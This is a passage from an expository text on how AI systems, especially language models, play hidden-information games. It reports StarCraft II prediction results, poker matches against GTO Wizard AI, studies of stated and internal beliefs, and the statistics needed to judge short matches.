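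The model predicted the player's own side well. Its error for the positions of the player's units and buildings was 3.46, compared with 8.37 for assuming that nothing would change. For enemy units, its error was 18.09, slightly worse than the 16.13 for assuming no change. Over five seconds, the player's own economy follows mostly from the rules and the player's orders, but the enemy's movements depend on plans that the current view doesn't show. Giving the model earlier views improved its predictions about the enemy only a little.

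Zhang and colleagues used the model to check decisions. A program proposes an action, the model predicts the result, and the program then keeps or changes the action. In their strongest set-up, this raised wins from 13 to 28 in 60 games against three levels of StarCraft II's built-in opponent. Much of the improvement was in running the economy, such as avoiding supply shortages, although the program also traded units more efficiently in battle.

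These games were paused while the program computed each decision. With a smaller version, a decision took about 12 seconds on average, more than twice the time span the model predicted ahead. In a real match, its prediction would be out of date before the program could act on it.

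## How language models handle hidden information in games

The programs in earlier sections learned or computed a strategy for a particular game. A general-purpose language model, such as GPT or Claude, learns mostly from text, which includes poker books, forum posts and solver output. To test one at poker, researchers describe the position in writing and ask for a legal action. To play well with hidden cards, a model has to work out what the opponent probably holds, choose an action that fits that belief, and avoid giving away its own hand. It can have one of these abilities without the others.

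### Results against a near-equilibrium player

The best evidence of how well language models play poker overall comes from matches against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial poker program. Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 hands against it without a calculator or solver. Li and colleagues repeated the test with newer models in April and May 2026. The table shows selected results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, adjusted for luck.

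| Player | Result | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 | 25 |
| GPT-5.3 | −160 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | −178 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 | 23 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −414 | 64 |
| Grok 4 | −600 | 77 |
| A player who always folds | −646 | 17 |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 | 131 |

Every model lost, but OpenAI's models cut their losses by nine-tenths in about three years. GPT-4 would have done better by folding every hand.

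Some of the losses come from models misreading their own cards, not from the cards they can't see. A model that misreads its hand can't correctly interpret an opponent's bet. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 misread its own hand about 2 percent of the time, usually by mistaking two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit. Li and colleagues quote a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 held three fours but described its hand as a king and a queen with "no pair".

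### Stating a belief

In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) asked language models what they believed about hidden states, which win rates don't show. They tested three small open models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, in five games: Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em, Liar's Dice, Goofspiel and a tiny form of Hex in which players can't see each other's marks. After the model chose each action, they sent a separate request that didn't mention the action and asked for the probability of each hidden state.

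The study measured how much probability would have to move for the model's answer to match the belief that Bayes' rule gives if the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy. If Bob holds the Queen in Kuhn poker and Alice bets, the correct belief is a 25 percent chance that she has the Jack and a 75 percent chance that she has the King. A model that answered 50 percent for each would be off by 0.25.

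On average, the three models' probability estimates were off by 0.25 to 0.29. This was better than giving every possibility the same probability, which would have been off by about 0.35. But it was worse than using the odds from the deal and ignoring everything the opponent did, which would have been off by only 0.17 to 0.23.

The models' beliefs moved further from the equilibrium answer when the prompt included a transcript of recent hands. This may not be a mistake, because one of the four opponents always bet. Its bets carried no information, so a model that took this into account should have moved away from the equilibrium belief.

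A model's internal activity may also contain more accurate information about hidden state than its written answers. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a hidden fact from each model's internal activity just before it acted. The probes were more accurate than the models' written answers in four of five tests, including one on guessing an opponent's card in a larger version of Kuhn poker with three players and 20 cards. The advantage didn't last, and by the third turn of that game, the match between changes in the internal belief and those required by Bayes' rule had fallen to less than half its starting level.

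### Acting on the belief

Kingston and colleagues also checked whether each action was a best reply to the belief the model stated. Between 39 and 53 percent of actions were, compared with the 36 to 38 percent expected from random choice. In the match-ups where a model's actions mostly depended on its situation, Qwen was 19 percentage points above chance, Mistral was 17 points above, and OLMo was 4 points below.

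Part of the mismatch may come from the questions. The one asking for a belief described an opponent who can't be exploited, while the one asking for an action didn't describe the opponent, so a model could answer each sensibly and still look inconsistent. Kingston and colleagues make no claim about larger models or models that reason at length before answering.

The larger models had a similar problem in a simpler setting. Sobotka and colleagues had them play repeated two-action games against an opponent who chose each action with a fixed probability. In about 95 percent of games, the model would have scored higher by playing the best reply to its own internal belief. Llama achieved only 34 percent of the possible improvement over random play. The models also favoured certain action letters, which explains some of the loss.

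In these games, a simple predictor trained on the record of past moves came close to the probes, so a player could have made most of the same gain by counting past moves. The gain from the probes therefore doesn't prove that the models knew the answer and ignored it. But the models' written beliefs would also have supported better play. When the researchers altered a model's internal activity to suggest a different opponent, its play shifted in the right direction in about 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. In the poker game, gpt-oss stayed near 50 percent.

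*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Lin et al., 2026) calls the mismatch between a model's written reasoning and its action a "knowing-doing gap".

Conversely, a model can choose well despite a wrong belief about its opponent. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes repeated games in which each side cooperates or defects. When the opponent moved at random, a model identified its type correctly only 26 percent of the time but chose the best action with probability 0.87. Always defecting is a safe reply when the opponent's type is uncertain, so the wrong belief did little harm. For the same reason, Red gained nothing in Stratego by learning whether a piece was a Scout.

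### Hiding a hand

Judging by the poker matches, models do worst at keeping their hands hard to read. When an opponent raises before the flop, GPT-5.3 re-raises only with its very best hands and calls with almost all the others. If a player re-raises only with a pair of aces, kings or queens, or with an ace and a king, a re-raise cuts the possible hands from 1,326 to 34, and the opponent can fold almost any other hand. A call also gives information away, because it rules out those 34 hands. A player at equilibrium would also re-raise with some weaker hands as bluffs.

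Provost and colleagues think this happens because the models look for the best play with the hand they hold and don't consider what they would do with other hands. Because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt, the losses in the table include little or no penalty for being readable. An opponent who studied GPT-5.3's habits could probably win more.

A model can also hide its hand by accident. In Kingston and colleagues' main test, OLMo took the same action in Kuhn poker whatever card it held, given the same seat and legal actions. Its opponent learned nothing from its bets, but OLMo also didn't use the advantage of holding a King. This result was sensitive to the test setup. The runs used temperature 0, a setting that makes a model give its most likely answer every time. Across all the games, actions never changed with the situation in 16 of 46 match-ups, and a slightly more random setting reduced this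 to 5. With an earlier version of the prompt, OLMo did vary its play in Kuhn poker.

Werewolf is a conversation game with hidden roles, in which villagers try to find the werewolves among them and the werewolves lie. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led a public Werewolf ranking in January 2026. Kelly works for Google DeepMind, which runs the ranking with Kaggle, a data science site. Each model gets one rating for playing both sides, so the ranking doesn't separate skill at lying from skill at catching liars.

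Hanabi requires the opposite skill, since a hint helps only if a partner can tell why a player gave it. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) scores models separately on the cards they play in five-player games and on how well they infer the reasons behind each other's actions. In the three-player test described earlier, a language model was the best partner for the human-like players, but the team still scored well below teams made up only of human-like players.

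### Why short matches prove little

Poker results vary a great deal from hand to hand. A common estimate of the standard deviation is 100 big blinds per 100 hands, or 10 big blinds for a single hand, because the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of hands. In thousandths of a big blind, the standard error of a win rate after n hands is

10,000 / √n

Professionals aim for an edge of 50. For a true edge of that size to be two standard errors above zero, the standard error must be 25, which requires n = (10,000 / 25)² = 160,000 hands. At 5,000 hands the standard error is 141.

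The standard deviation may be higher than the estimated 100 big blinds per 100 hands. Wizwand's *Heads-up No-Limit Hold'em Poker on Slumbot benchmark agent* lists a language model that won 134 thousandths of a big blind per hand against Slumbot over 30,000 hands, with a 95 percent margin of 129. These figures imply a standard deviation of about 114, which raises the number of hands required to about 208,000.

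Raw results can be misleading. In Provost and colleagues' matches against GTO Wizard AI, GPT-5.4 won 290 per hand and Claude Opus 4.6 won 209, but after adjusting for luck, they had lost 178 and 204.

Most tournaments between models are shorter than the calculation requires:

- PokerBattle.ai seated nine models at full tables for five days, according to Rocking Robots' *LLMs sit down at the poker table and show their limits*.
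- Ohanian (2026), in *LLM Poker Arena*, ran 1,000-hand matches between every pair of six models.
- Vals AI's *Poker Agent* had 17 models play 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables.
- *Poker Arena* tested seven models over 50 sessions of 1,000 hands.

The table gives the standard error for each, assuming the same 10 big blinds per hand and no luck adjustment.

| Tournament | Hands per model | Standard error |
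|---|---|---|
| PokerBattle.ai | 3,799 | 162 |
| Ohanian | 5,000 | 141 |
| Vals AI | About 11,800, if all models sat equally often | 92 |
| *Poker Arena* | 50,000, if all models played every session | 45 |

OpenAI's o3 won PokerBattle.ai with a profit of $36,691, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with $33,641, according to SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results*. With a big blind of $20, o3 won 483 thousandths of a big blind per hand and Claude won 443, a gap far too small to tell the two apart. In the same results, Llama 4 lost its whole $100,000 bankroll, about as much as the top three won between them, so the ranking may mostly reflect who took the most from the weakest player. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that most of the models struggled with bluffing and basic arithmetic.

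A large enough winning margin is detectable even in a short match. Ohanian reports that GPT-5.2 won 1,433 per hand, about ten standard errors. But this margin reflects how badly the other models played. GPT-5.2's successors, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, lost to GTO Wizard AI.

Longer matches are expensive. When Provost and colleagues had GPT-5.4 play 5,000 hands, it took 636 hours and cost $1,915. At that rate, 160,000 hands would cost about $61,000 and take about 20,000 hours of computing, though many hands can be played at once.

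### Removing luck from the results

Playing every deal twice is a simple way to reduce the effect of luck. In Softmax's matches, the players play two hands with the same shuffled deck and swap seats between them. If one player gets aces in the first hand, the other gets them in the second, so the difference in their total winnings comes mostly from how they played. Some luck remains, since a player may bluff in one hand and not in the other.

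GameLab's *Can frontier AI models actually play Gin Rummy?* describes the same design for gin rummy, a card game in which players collect sets and runs and can't see each other's hands. In GameLab's *AI Model Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.6 won 69 of its 80 games, Gemini 3 Pro won 55 and GPT-5.2 won 48. Even if swapping seats did not reduce the effect of luck, Claude Opus 4.6's lead over Gemini 3 Pro would be about 2.7 standard errors. Under the same assumption, Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 would be only 1.2 standard errors.

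The matches against GTO Wizard AI were adjusted for luck with AIVAT, a method introduced by Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016). It subtracts an estimate of how lucky each random event was from a player's result. In Kuhn poker, Alice's average is −1/18 of a chip over all deals and 7/6 when she has the King, so being dealt a King is worth 1.22 chips of luck. If she then wins 1 chip, her adjusted result is −0.22. Being dealt a Jack is worth −0.94 chips, so if she loses 1 chip, her adjusted result is −0.06. The adjustment reduces the gap between these two results from 2 chips to 0.17. The corrections average zero over all deals, so they favour neither side, even if the estimates are poor.

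AIVAT can also adjust for the random choices of any player whose exact strategy is available. GTO Wizard AI can supply the probabilities of its actions, but a language model has no list of them, so a match between two models does not get this adjustment. AIVAT reduces the number of hands needed by a factor of more than ten. At the precision Provost and colleagues achieved, detecting an edge of 50 would take about 7,400 hands for GPT-5.3 and about 15,400 for Claude Opus 4.6.

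### What rules, training and solvers add

Li and colleagues improved the models' play without training them. Their system, PokerSkill, uses ordinary code to classify the player's hand, the shared cards and the betting so far, then gives the model only the expert advice that fits. Each type of hand also has a budget for how much betting it can support, and every bet uses some of it. The model chooses among the actions that remain. The system doesn't use a solver during play, though the poker players who wrote its rules had studied solver strategies.

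| Player | Alone | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 | −57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 | −80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 | −87 |
| The rules with no language model | | −132 |

The rules alone did as well as GPT-5.5 alone, and the combination beat both. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each improved by a little over two standard errors, and Claude Opus 4.7 by about one. Li and colleagues argue that the models know the relevant principles but apply the wrong one when playing. The results fit that explanation, but the code also reads the cards correctly and removes bad options. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. All three models lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot had, though none of them played Slumbot.

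Training on game records can make even a small model competitive. *SpinGPT* (2025) trains an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama on a professional's play, then refines it on hands generated by a solver. The version from before the solver stage is the language model in Wizwand's list that beat Slumbot by 134. The margin of error is nearly as large, so the true edge could be close to zero.

PokerBench tests language models on single decisions instead of whole matches, using 11,000 poker situations with solver answers. Li and colleagues note that models trained on such data still fall short of solvers.

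Lin and colleagues first trained a model to imitate good play and rewarded it step by step. Its explanations sounded more like a professional's, but its play remained inaccurate. They then let the model call a solver while playing. This version, ToolPoker, played best in their tests, and its explanations closely followed game theory. The solver works out the equilibrium actions, including how often to bluff, so ToolPoker's results don't show that the language model can do this itself.
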